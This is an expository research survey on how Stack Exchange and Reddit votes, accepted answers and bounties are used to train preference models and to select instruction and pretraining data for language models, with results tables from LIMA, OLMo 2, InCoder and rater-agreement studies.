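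In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained preference models without votes. They cut web pages about mathematics into passages, split each passage in two, and trained the models to score the true continuation above continuations taken from other passages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 73.8 on RewardBench. As a rough comparison, that is higher than the 69.0 from Quora votes and about 11 points below Stack Exchange.

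The gap suggests that training on Stack Exchange votes does more than give a model practice at matching text to its context, but the comparison is too uneven to measure how much more. Fan and colleagues used 11 million tokens, while 800,000 pairs of WorldPM's average length would contain about 1.6 billion. They also started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

In their reinforcement-learning experiments, a small Llama model solved 26.8% of a set of mathematics problems before this training and 42.0% after training with their preference model. It still reached 39.9% when trained with a preference model that had received no preference training. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than what the preference model had learned.

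To test the value of votes fairly, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same Stack Exchange answers. They would train one to score higher-voted answers above lower-voted ones, and the other to score a question's own answers above answers to other questions. If they then fine-tuned both on the same human comparisons, any remaining difference would be due to the votes. They would probably have to rebuild the pairs from the public data dump, because Hugging Face's page for Wang and colleagues' study links to the trained models but not to a dataset.

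## Highly voted answers as instruction data

For instruction tuning, the other use of votes, a developer usually keeps the best-rated answer to each question and discards the rest.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 requests and responses, 400 of them from Stack Exchange, without a preference model or reinforcement learning. On 300 test requests, people judged the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples.

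### The 1,000 examples

| Source | Examples | Average response in tokens | Use of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | Top-voted answer |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | Top-voted answer |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | None |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 | Shortlist for choosing by hand |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | None |
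| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 | None |

Stack Exchange supplied 40% of the examples but only about 31% of the response text. More than half of the text came from wikiHow, a moderated site of how-to articles. Training by imitation usually gives every token the same weight, so the model probably learned more from wikiHow's articles than from Stack Exchange's upvoted answers.

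Zhou and colleagues trusted votes less on Reddit, where a witty comment often gets more votes than a serious one. They picked stories by hand from the most upvoted posts on WritingPrompts. They also took 70 popular questions for the test set from AskReddit, a forum for general questions, but used none of the answers, which they considered unreliable.

### From the whole network to 400 answers

The researchers divided Stack Exchange into 75 science and technology sites and 99 others, such as those on cooking and travel, and dropped five niche sites. They drew 200 questions from each group. Sampling in proportion to size would have filled the first group's sample with programming questions, so they used a sampling temperature of 3. In the usual form of this method, a site with n questions gets a weight of n^(1/3), so a site with 1,000 times as many questions as another is only 10 times as likely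 to supply an example.

Zhou and colleagues took the highest-scoring questions from each site, so votes determined which questions were used as well as which answers. They write that these questions made sense from the title alone, but that they used the longer description as the prompt for some examples. The prompts average almost 120 tokens, far more than a title, so many must have been descriptions.

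The dataset includes the highest-scoring answer to each question, whether or not the asker had accepted it, provided it had at least 10 net votes. A popular question on a large site nearly always has an answer with that many votes, so the minimum probably excluded more questions from small sites.

The remaining filters, which did not use votes, removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers written in the first person ("I", "my"), and answers that referred to other answers or to the site itself. The researchers also removed links, images and most formatting, but kept code blocks and lists.

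On the example page with net votes of 47, 14, 12, 3 and −2, only the answer with 47 votes could qualify. If that answer were a three-line fix, the length filter would remove it and the page would contribute no data, because the researchers chose the top answer before applying the other filters. This recipe is therefore poorly suited to short answers, even highly voted ones that solved the problem for thousands of readers.

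The first-person filter makes sense for an assistant that has no personal experience to describe. It also removes any answer whose author admits "I'm not sure this works on older versions", so the training data contains fewer examples of people expressing uncertainty. The filter did not fully prevent the model from writing as if it were a forum user. When a test request asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA replied that it had used a common medicine to quiet dogs before, and explained how to give it.

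### How much the votes contributed

Zhou and colleagues tested parts of the recipe on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They used 2,000 training examples because training was less stable with 1,000. Each model wrote five answers to every test request, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6.

The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored 0.5 points higher than the one trained on unfiltered answers. The filter used both vote rules and style rules, and the unfiltered set used neither, so the difference reflects their combined effect.

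The grading instructions favor the style rules. An answer needs detail to earn a 4, and the description of a 6 calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A minimum of 1,200 characters pushes a model towards detailed answers regardless of votes.

Length and layout can't explain everything, though. The wikiHow articles in LIMA are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange answers and have numbered parts and steps. Yet a model trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles scored significantly lower than the one trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers. Zhou and colleagues credit the greater variety of Stack Exchange's questions, since every wikiHow prompt is a how-to question, though they admit the two sources differ in other ways.

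Separating the effect of votes from that of the style rules would take two more models, one trained on top-voted answers of any length and style, and another trained on answers that pass the style rules regardless of votes. Without them, votes could account for anything from almost none to most of the 0.5 points, though the grading instructions make a small share more likely.

Zhou and colleagues increased the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold, and the grades from GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed level. The grader may have missed gains in accuracy, but the result still weakens the case for using votes in this kind of training. If imitation stops improving after 2,000 answers, a small team can read that many and make its own selection, so votes save it only the work of finding candidates.

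As the full-size model trained, its predictions of 2,000 unseen Stack Exchange examples got worse, but the answers it wrote earned higher grades from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhou and colleagues therefore couldn't use those predictions to decide when to stop training. They chose the final version by reading the model's answers to 50 development requests.

### The claim that tuning teaches format

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They propose that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use with people. On this view, the 400 Stack Exchange answers showed LLaMA what a helpful answer looks like but taught it hardly anything about programming or cooking.

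Two smaller experiments fit the claim. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations with more than one turn, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns in conversation. After the researchers added 30 conversations, 20 of them edited from Stack Exchange comment threads, it failed in 1 of 46 turns. In the other experiment, they added six examples with special formatting, such as a product page with set headings, and the model could then write a structured marketing plan, although its examples didn't include a marketing plan.

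If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to write an answer, votes are a roundabout way to choose training answers. Readers vote for an answer because it solved their problem, and a developer can check how it is written without votes.

### Long answers that nobody voted for

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested a much cruder filter, length. They trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca, whose responses were written by an older OpenAI model. Alpaca is known for wrong answers and impossible requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated most of these long responses 3.5 out of 5 for quality, below the 4.5 that an earlier filtering project required.

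With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat one trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of comparisons, lost in 28.3%, and tied in the rest. It also came out ahead when the judge was PaLM 2, a Google model.

Language models favour long answers when they act as judges, which may have affected this comparison. Zhao and colleagues reply that the two models wrote answers of similar length on these tests, and that LIMA's training responses were more than twice as long as the ones from Alpaca. However, they did not include the LIMA-trained model when they forced models to write answers of equal length or when they asked people to judge. They compared the long-response model only with models trained on other Alpaca data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test with 805 requests, the long-response model's answers were a third longer than the LIMA-trained model's.

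The advantage was also smaller on standard benchmarks, and it didn't hold for every language model. AlpacaEval scores are the percentage of wins against GPT-4 Turbo, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Language model | AlpacaEval, LIMA | AlpacaEval, longest | MT-Bench, LIMA | MT-Bench, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.74 | 3.16 | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.64 | 4.80 | 5.18 | 5.32 |
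| Mistral 7B | 6.76 | 7.13 | 6.18 | 5.80 |

LIMA did better on questions with known answers, raising Llama 2 7B's average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests from 53.1% to 55.9%, while the long Alpaca responses added only about one point. Zhao and colleagues suggest that good examples help a model apply what it already knows. Careful human writing may therefore have a benefit that doesn't show up in ratings of chat answers, but because LIMA mixes several sources, we can't tell how much the voted answers contributed.

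Rewriting worked better than either filter. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise each long response and then write an improved version. Models trained on the improved versions won 59.9% of comparisons with LIMA-trained models and lost 20.2%, averaged over the three language models. A developer could use votes to select Stack Exchange answers for their content, then have another model rewrite them to improve the style.

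The study shows that a training set can match LIMA without votes. A direct test of the value of votes would compare the longest Stack Exchange answers with the highest-voted ones of the same length.

### Later tests of the claim

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. They defined superficial gains as those a model could get from changes to its last layer alone, which turns its internal calculations into words. Such changes accounted for a large part of the improvement in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but reasoning tasks such as school mathematics needed deeper changes. This makes it harder to apply LIMA's argument to Stack Exchange data, because the network's strongest subjects are technical and demand reasoning.

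Other critics showed that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more tuning than LIMA used. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute continues because nobody had defined the claim precisely. They propose to measure the length of the shortest program that makes a pretrained model reach a given score:

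C(T at δ, given θ) = the smallest length of a program P for which P, using the weights θ, scores at least δ on task T

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or weight changes, all of which count towards its length. The pretrained model doesn't count. The claim is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that work. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph, raised Olmo 3 32B's score on a test of school mathematics to 72.2%. Without such a program, the three models they studied scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the same model's score to 78.4%, and much longer ones added little. They also found that changing only the last layer, as Chen and colleagues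 did, produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so this method is a poor test of how superficial tuning is.

The experiments support LIMA's claim that a small amount of tuning can improve a model a lot. They don't show that this tuning teaches only format, since a short program can contain anything, including a worked example of the right method. The best results can still require a large program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed more than 6 gigabytes to get from its pretrained version to its highest mathematics score.

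The size of the training set matters to a developer who chooses answers by vote. A few hundred answers can do little more than show the model how to respond, and a wrong fact in one of them is unlikely to affect much else the model writes. A model trained on millions of answers has a real chance of learning their content, so mistakes that voters overlooked become more of a concern.

### Votes and acceptance in larger training sets

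The Allen Institute for AI used upvoted answers to train its open model OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a second stage of training, called mid-training, which was shorter than pretraining and used higher-quality data. One source was the September 2024 Stack Exchange dump. The institute kept only questions with an accepted answer, then removed pairs in which the question had fewer than 3 votes or the answer fewer than 5. It joined each question to its answer with blank lines and set no limits on length or style.

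As worded, the rule would keep the answers with 47, 14 and 12 votes from the example page, provided that the question had 3 votes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, restates the rule as a filter for pairs "with an accepted answer", which could mean keeping only the accepted answer, with 12 votes. Under the first reading, votes determine which answers are kept, and acceptance shows only that the page solved somebody's problem. Under the second, the asker picks the answer, and votes are used only to confirm that choice.

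The filter left 1.26 billion tokens. The smallest OLMo 2 mixture, of 50 billion tokens, used them once, and they made up about 2.5% of it. The largest, of 300 billion, used them four times, and they made up 1.7%.

The institute's tests can't isolate the effect of the Stack Exchange answers. In one comparison, it added both the answers and Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions, to a mixture of web, reference and mathematics text. The average score on tasks that require a written answer rose from 69.7 to 70.2, while the score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 52.0 to 46.5. Flan probably caused any difference, since it made up 6.7% of the resulting mixture and the answers only 0.5%.

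The mid-training data for the institute's next model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), includes no set of Stack Exchange questions and answers. Almost 6% of the mixture instead consists of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from posts and comments on academic Reddit forums. In a short trial, these questions raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 3 points compared with web text alone.

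Some developers also consider who wrote an answer. *YuLan* (2024), a report on an open language model, describes a filter for forum answers that combines upvotes with the author's standing and a minimum length, which is lower for highly rated users. An author's record is useful when an answer has only three or four votes. But on Stack Exchange, reputation comes largely from earlier votes, so the filter counts more votes without adding a different kind of evidence. It can also favour a respected author who writes outside their subject.

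Votes don't reflect faults introduced after the voting. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that many answers in the Stack Overflow dump used for its programming model were attached to the wrong questions because of formatting errors. A popular answer keeps its high score even when it is paired with an unrelated question. The developers had a Llama 2 chat model rate 20,000 question-answer pairs to help build a quality filter, then removed every question whose pairs had too low an average score. This catches mismatches, but it also discards a good answer if the other answers to the same question score badly enough.

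### Votes that choose web pages

Votes on a single Reddit forum have helped select far more training text than they directly label. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on selecting web pages for pretraining, trained a small classifier to tell good documents from ordinary ones. Half of the 400,000 training examples were random web pages, used as bad examples. Of the good examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, and the rest came from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each forum example combined a question with its top-scoring answer. The project used only questions that had at least three comments and a top answer with a score of at least 5. It then kept the 10% of web documents that the classifier scored highest.

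Other projects reused the classifier, including OLMo 2 and *GneissWeb* (2025), another set of web text for pretraining. A few votes on a question about why the sky is blue could therefore affect which pages about medicine or law a later model is trained on.

It is doubtful that the classifier learned much from the votes. Its bad examples came from elsewhere on the web, so it was never trained to distinguish popular answers from unpopular ones. It could succeed by recognising the style of a forum answer or a chatbot's reply. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a page's score the most, and they include "ELI5" (the forum's abbreviation), "Question:", "Answer:" and "Edit:", which Reddit users write when they add to a comment. Unpopular answers contain these words too. Retraining the classifier with randomly chosen answers from the same forum would show whether the votes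 mattered.

### Writing the score into the text

A developer can also keep the weaker answers and tell the model how well each one did. Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2022) did this in *InCoder*, with a model for writing and completing programs. They included up to ten answers per Stack Overflow question, in order of score, and left out any with a negative score. The example page would supply four answers.

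The training text included a label for the votes on each question and answer, with six possible levels. The lowest level covers the bottom half of all scores, each of the next four covers half of what remains, and the highest covers roughly the top 3%. The label came at the start of the document in a randomly chosen half of cases and at the end in the rest.

The label's position changes what the model learns. When the label comes first, the model learns to write text that gets that score, and a user can later ask for the highest score. When the label comes last, the model learns to estimate the score from the text, much as a preference model does. The method resembles the GOOD and BAD labels of Askell and colleagues, but it doesn't need pairs, so even questions with a single answer are useful.

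The labels are rough, however. Most answers have few votes, so an answer that nobody noticed shares the lowest level with one that readers found mediocre. The levels also compare answers across all of Stack Overflow, so a passable answer about a common error can get a higher label than a careful answer about a rare one. A user who asks for the highest level may therefore get text that sounds like an answer to a popular question. The model can also learn from the order of the answers that the first one on a page has the most votes, without judging its quality.

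### Forum answers as references

Reinforcement learning can train a model on a forum answer without teaching it to copy the wording. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes the general method with answers written by experts. The model writes its own answer y to a request x, and a program or another model compares it with a reference answer a and returns a reward r(x, a, y). This reward replaces the preference model's score in RLHF.

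A developer could use an accepted or highly voted answer as a reference to compare the model's answers against. The model wouldn't pick up the forum's habits of speech, so LIMA's first-person filter would be unnecessary. A three-line fix would be as useful as a long explanation, and possibly more useful, because a short result is easier to compare.

Using a highly voted answer as the reference for a reward carries different risks from training the model to imitate it. If the reference is wrong, the model is rewarded for repeating the mistake and gets no reward for a correct answer. The page may also contain several good solutions. Suppose the reference answer has 47 votes, and the model independently finds the method in the accepted answer, which has 12. A strict comparison would mark the model wrong, although the asker chose that method. Accepting a match with any well-rated answer on the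 page would reduce this problem, but it would also reward the model for repeating mistakes in any of those answers.

Even with expert references, a program can fail to find the final result in a long answer, and a model acting as judge also makes errors. Forum answers make checking harder because many explain or advise and have no single result to check. The method therefore suits a question about the value of an integral much better than one about how to organise a large program.

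## How closely votes agree with other judgments of helpfulness

A developer who labels pairs of answers by votes assumes that the answer with more votes is more helpful. Researchers can check this assumption only against other people's judgments, such as the asker's or a rater's. Voters, askers and raters know and want different things, so some disagreement is expected even if nobody has made a mistake.

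### The asker, the crowd and the rater

Askers can usually find out whether an answer solves their problem, but they may not know enough to tell a sound method from one that happens to work. They also care mainly about their own case. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) found that askers were more likely to accept answers whose text resembled the question.

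In *Accepted Answer?*, a post on the question-and-answer site Codidact, Baker (2020) objects to giving the asker what amounts to a "super vote". Stack Overflow set out to build a permanent collection for many readers, and Baker sees no reason why the first person to have a problem should decide which answer is best for everyone else. The objection is weaker for training an assistant, because an assistant answers one person at a time, and that person is in much the same position as an asker. However, an acceptance mark shows only the asker's favourite answer and doesn't rank the others.

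Many voters are among the later readers Baker has in mind, so they judge on those readers' behalf. But they vote for different reasons, and the vote total doesn't record those reasons.

A rater usually doesn't have the problem and may not know the subject, so the written instructions matter a great deal. Rosset and colleagues gave their raters several pages of definitions covering usefulness, relevance, truthfulness, thoroughness and groundedness (whether reliable sources support the main claims). If someone asks how many trees produce enough oxygen for one person, a useful answer by these definitions shows the calculation as well as the number. The definitions also discourage answers that lean on personal experience. A three-line fix from someone who had the same error last week could please the asker and get hundreds of votes, but still be rated poorly.

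### How often the asker and the crowd agree

*The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of voting and acceptance across Stack Exchange, found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and whether the asker accepted it. A correlation of 0 would mean the two are unrelated, and 1 would mean they rise together perfectly.

This correlation is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, at least if the calculation pools answers from different pages. For example, three pages might each have two answers, with 200 and 100 votes on the first page, 4 and 2 on the second, and 2 and 1 on the third. If every asker accepted the answer with more votes, askers and voters would agree on all three pages. Yet the correlation between votes and acceptance over the six answers would be only about 0.23, because the rejected answer on the first page has far more votes than the accepted answers on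 the other two.

A more useful figure for building preference pairs is the share of pages on which the accepted answer also has the most votes. Developers can count this from the data dump and should compare it with chance, since on a page with two answers, an asker and a crowd choosing at random would agree half the time. Disagreements do occur. The Populist badge exists because of them, and *Two Perspectives on Software Documentation Quality in Stack* (Ellmann and Schnecke, 2018) reproduces a question on which the asker accepted one answer and the community favoured another.

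Even a high rate of agreement between votes and acceptance would be hard to interpret, because askers may follow the votes or voters may follow the accepted mark. Gantayat, Dhoolia and colleagues (2015) examined this question in *The Synergy between Voting and Acceptance of Answers on StackOverflow*, using all the site's posts from its first six years. *The Myopia of Crowds* offers part of an answer by separating the votes cast before acceptance from those cast after it. Voters already tended to favour the answer that the asker would later accept, and they usually favoured it more strongly once it was marked as accepted.

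The same study suggests that highly voted answers may be a better standard of quality than accepted ones, because voters seemed to rely less than askers on shortcuts such as an answer's position on the page. Voters may therefore pay more attention to the text, but this doesn't mean they judge it correctly, since even a careful reader may not run the code.

### Raters and votes on human answers

Rosset and colleagues had raters choose between the top-voted answer and the worst answer on the page for 134 Stack Exchange questions. The raters chose the top-voted answer 79.1% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

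These are also the easiest pairs, with the widest vote gap on each page. Agreement is probably much lower on a pair with 14 and 12 votes. The researchers had decided to drop any type of training pair if raters agreed with the intended label less than 70% of the time. Vote pairs passed, but the check compared only the highest-voted answer with the lowest-voted, and training also used closer pairs.

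Some of the remaining 21% was probably due to rater error. When raters compared the top-voted answer with an answer to a different, related question, they chose the top-voted one only 73.9% of the time, and it is very unlikely that the answer to the other question was more helpful in a quarter of cases.

Raters also struggled with planted errors. Rosset and colleagues had ChatGPT break an answer into claims, make some false but believable, and rejoin them. Raters chose the top-voted human answer over this text in only 61.0% of 556 pairs, while GPT-4, given the same definitions, chose the human answer 87.2% of the time. So a developer can't assume that raters are right whenever they disagree with voters. Raters may know less about the subject than voters do, and someone who doesn't need to use an answer can miss a mistake in fluent writing.

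### ChatGPT against the popular answer

Raters also compared the top-voted human answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same question. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, and 63% when it could use web search results. Each comparison covered 556 pairs, so neither result is likely to be due to chance. But the preference was mild. On a scale from 1 to 10, raters scored ChatGPT's answers without search results half a point higher on average than the human answers.

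GPT-4 narrowly reversed the result, preferring the human answer 52.7% of the time. The raters' instructions may have helped ChatGPT because they called for depth, several perspectives and clear next steps, which chatbots tend to provide. The instructions also called for truthfulness, but the test with planted errors suggests that raters were not good at checking it.

Programmers in another study from the same period mostly favoured the human answer. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions with the accepted answers. The researchers found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and considered 77% wordy. A small group of programmers who saw both answers preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, largely because it was thorough and well written. They overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

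Differences in the raters and the human answers help reconcile the two results. Kabir and colleagues' participants knew how to program and judged programming answers, while Rosset and colleagues' raters judged questions from across the network, on subjects from biology to systems administration. One study used the human answer the asker had accepted, and the other used the one with the most votes. Both studies evaluated an early chatbot, and current models make far fewer mistakes on questions of this kind, so the error rates are out of date. However, people in both studies had trouble noticing errors in fluent text, and better models don't necessarily make errors easier to notice.

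### A model trained on votes alone

Rosset and colleagues found that a preference model trained on votes did not agree with raters on a chatbot's answers, even if raters mostly agree with votes on human answers.

They wrote or collected 500 difficult questions with no single right answer and generated seven answers to each, using GPT-4, ChatGPT, an open model called Vicuna, OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, and versions of GPT-4 and Vicuna that could search the web. At least three raters judged each pair of answers, and they could not call a tie. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The preference model counted as agreeing with the raters when it gave a higher score to the answer most of them had chosen.

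The researchers trained versions of the same small model, with about 220 million parameters, on increasingly varied pairs. Each version had the same number of training steps.

| Training pairs | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% |
| Plus answers to related questions | 34.2% |
| Plus ChatGPT answers based on search results | 56.5% |
| Plus ChatGPT answers with planted errors or irrelevant sources | 65.9% |
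| Plus ChatGPT's mergers of the two top-voted answers | 66.8% |

GPT-4 agreed with the raters 65.4% of the time and called another 8.9% of the pairs ties.

Agreement of 38.3% is worse than guessing. Reversing every choice the vote-trained model made would have matched the raters on about 62% of pairs, close to the best version. The model had therefore learned something that applied consistently to machine-written answers, but its choices tended to be the opposite of the raters'.

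The vote-trained model ranked the seven answers in nearly the opposite order from the version trained on all the pairs, and the raters' choices support the second ranking, at least at the top. Rosset and colleagues report an average for each answer in which first place counts as 1, second place as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. The vote-trained model gave text-davinci-003, the oldest of the language models, the highest average, 0.67, and gave GPT-4's unaided answer 0.22. The version trained on all the pairs gave them 0.20 and 0.69. The raters preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, and the vote-trained model agreed with them on only 28% of those pairs.

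### What the forum pairs lacked

Rosset and colleagues blame noise in the votes, the scarcity of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange, and differences in style between human and machine writing. We can use their own results to judge between these explanations.

Noise can't explain agreement below 50%, because random mistakes in the labels would only push agreement towards one half.

The scarcity of irrelevant answers doesn't explain the low agreement with raters either. Adding answers to related questions supplied millions of irrelevant examples, but agreement fell from 38.3% to 34.2%. Agreement rose above chance only when the training pairs included text written by ChatGPT.

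The remaining explanation is the machine-written text, and another test supports it more directly. When ChatGPT merged the two top-voted answers to a question, raters preferred the result to the top-voted answer 80.3% of the time, but the vote-trained model scored the merged answer higher in only 25.7% of such pairs. The model had learned from varied forum answers, all written by people, and it gave low scores to a style it had never seen. This may also be why text-davinci-003 did so well, if its plainer answers looked more like forum posts, though the researchers didn't test that.

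In a different task, Rosset and colleagues mixed the answers to each Stack Exchange question with about 40 answers to related questions. They scored each model by how high it ranked the most popular answer, again counting first place as 1 and second as 1/2. The model trained on votes alone averaged 0.31, and adding answers to related questions to its training raised this to 0.64. The improvement isn't surprising, since the test used the same kind of wrong answer as the training. But a preference model that can't reject a good answer to another question is poorly suited to RLHF, where a language model may learn to produce confident, general text that earns a high score whatever the user asked.

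The final 66.8% agreement partly measures how well the preference model learned one list of principles, because the researchers built the extra training pairs to illustrate that list and also gave it to the raters as instructions. A developer whose users care about something else, such as a quick reply, could see a smaller gain.

The test also depended heavily on which system had written each answer. A judge that ignored the text and always chose the system raters preferred more often in that type of comparison would agree with the raters about 71% of the time, averaged over the nine types. That is more often than GPT-4 or the best preference model. The comparison isn't fair, because such a judge needs to know the raters' overall preferences in advance. But it shows that the vote-trained model mostly failed at the fairly coarse task of telling better systems from worse ones, rather than at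 close decisions between two good answers.

### A larger model and a different test

The vote-trained model was tiny by current standards, which might be why it failed. StackLLaMA's preference model is about thirty times as large, with 7 billion parameters. Rosset and colleagues tested this larger model on comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. Each comparison contains two WebGPT answers to the same question and a person's choice between them.

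| Method | Accuracy on WebGPT comparisons |
|---|---|
| Small model trained on votes alone | 51.1% |
| StackLLaMA's preference model | 56.1% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 56.7% |
| Small model trained on all the pairs | 58.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter model trained on all the pairs, with margins from GPT-4 | 61.3% |

The test used 17,622 comparisons in which people had a clear preference, so the figures are precise to within a percentage point. StackLLaMA's preference model did no better than a rule that counts words, even though the preferred answers were only about ten words longer on average. Its larger size may explain why it beat the small vote-trained model, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size.

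The WebGPT results are less extreme than those on the 500 research questions, where the model trained on votes did worse than chance. Both WebGPT answers come from the same system and share a style, so a preference model has little to distinguish them by, and a bias against machine-written text would not make it consistently favour the wrong one. The Open Assistant preference model reached 76.5%, but it had been trained on WebGPT data, so its score can't be compared with the others.

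The same weakness may explain SteamSHP-XL's near-chance accuracy on Meta's pairs and WorldPM's lack of progress on subjective tests. Fine-tuning on machine-written answers can help a preference model apply what it learned from votes.

### How much of a vote can be put into words

Unlike raters, voters don't work from written criteria. If a list of criteria could reproduce voters' choices, a developer might have raters or a language model use it to judge new answers, including machine-written ones. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such lists reproduce voters' choices in seven fields, including programming and mathematics.

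For Stack Overflow and Mathematics Stack Exchange, they tried to predict which answers had high votes, which answer the asker accepted, and which answer won a bounty. A bounty is a number of reputation points that a user, either the asker or someone else interested in the question, offers to attract answers and then awards to one of them. That user has a problem to solve, as an asker does, but has also committed points and must decide before a deadline.

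The researchers had language models read labelled examples and propose criteria that might separate the winning answers from the rest. They also drew on a large collection of criteria from published rubrics, professional guides and community rules. A program or a language model then scored every answer on each criterion, and a prediction model learned how to combine the scores. For accepted mathematics answers, the most useful criteria included whether every step follows from the last and whether the argument is brief and clear.

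Next, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the text of the answers, with and without the criterion scores, and used the better result. If this model predicted the winners better than the criteria did, the text must have contained something the criteria did not cover.

The table gives the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, a measure known as AUC. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column is the share of the text model's advantage over guessing that the criteria also achieved:

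share = (criteria − 0.5) / (text model − 0.5)

| Prediction | Criteria | Text model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, accepted | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Stack Overflow, bounty | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |
| Stack Overflow, votes | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Mathematics, accepted | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Mathematics, bounty | 0.714 | 0.738 | 90% |
| Mathematics, votes | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |

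On Stack Overflow, stated criteria captured about nine tenths of what the text model could predict, regardless of who was judging. Across all seven fields in the study, however, criteria captured the least in community votes and the most in deliberate selections such as prizes. Spangher and colleagues connect this pattern with the larger number of people who take part in a vote. Programmers' votes seem easier to explain than readers' votes on short stories, perhaps because most programming answers have an obvious purpose.

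Most of the criteria that worked did not check correctness. For accepted mathematics answers, no program that checked formulas or proofs scored above 0.55, barely better than guessing. Askers may accept explanations they can follow without always being able to tell whether the explanations are correct. The programs may also have been weak, since few people write forum answers in a form that a computer can verify. The study doesn't separate these two possibilities, so it doesn't show that correctness hardly matters to askers.

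### Why the shares are uncertain

The criteria captured 92% of the text model's advantage for accepted mathematics answers, but that advantage was small, as the model scored only 0.644. Most of what decides acceptance there is either absent from the answer's text or something the model couldn't find. The asker's background, the other answers on the page and when each one arrived are all likely to matter.

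The result for accepted mathematics answers is also unstable. When Spangher and colleagues compared several methods of finding criteria, their own criteria scored 0.574, against the same 0.644 for the text model, which would be a share of 51%. Elsewhere they report scores of 0.65 to 0.66 for the best criteria, which is higher than the text model's score. These results suggest that criteria predict acceptance on the mathematics site only slightly better than chance, like everything else the researchers tried, and that the exact share means little.

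More searching could raise some of the other shares. For mathematics votes, more rounds of proposing criteria raised the score from 0.611 to 0.640 and the share from 59% to 74%. A later search, on a different sample, added 0.024 for Stack Overflow bounties, as much as the entire gap in the table. For mathematics bounties, that search reduced the gap on its own sample from 0.085 to 0.048. None of the criteria came from a specialist writing for the study, so an experienced Stack Overflow user might find others.

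On the mathematics site, the labels combine the asker's judgment with the voters'. The acceptance test counted an accepted answer as a winner only if it also had at least 3 net votes. The large mathematics dataset that the researchers built for votes has a similar rule. It counts an answer as good only if the asker accepted it and it has at least 3 net votes, and as bad if it has zero or fewer. On the earlier example page, the accepted answer with 12 votes would be good and the one with −2 would be bad, while the one with 47 would be excluded because the asker didn't accept it. The researchers then discard every question that has both a good and a bad answer, so the page would supply no data. These rules give cleaner labels, but they make the mathematics results a poor guide to how askers and voters differ.

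The criteria did well partly because a model had learned from votes, acceptances or bounties how much each criterion should count. If a developer replaced votes with a written list of the criteria, a rater or language model using the list would have to guess these weights. Votes could still be useful for setting them, and that would probably take far fewer votes than training a preference model on the full text.

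Small gaps can also matter more when the task is to pick a single answer. Spangher and colleagues had both methods choose the best answer to each mathematics question. Although the difference in the table is small, the text model picked the accepted answer 6.7 percentage points more often than the criteria did (95% interval 2.9 to 10.3). Answers on the same page often have similar scores, so a slight improvement can change which one ranks first. With votes instead of accepted answers, the text model's lead was only 1.4 points.

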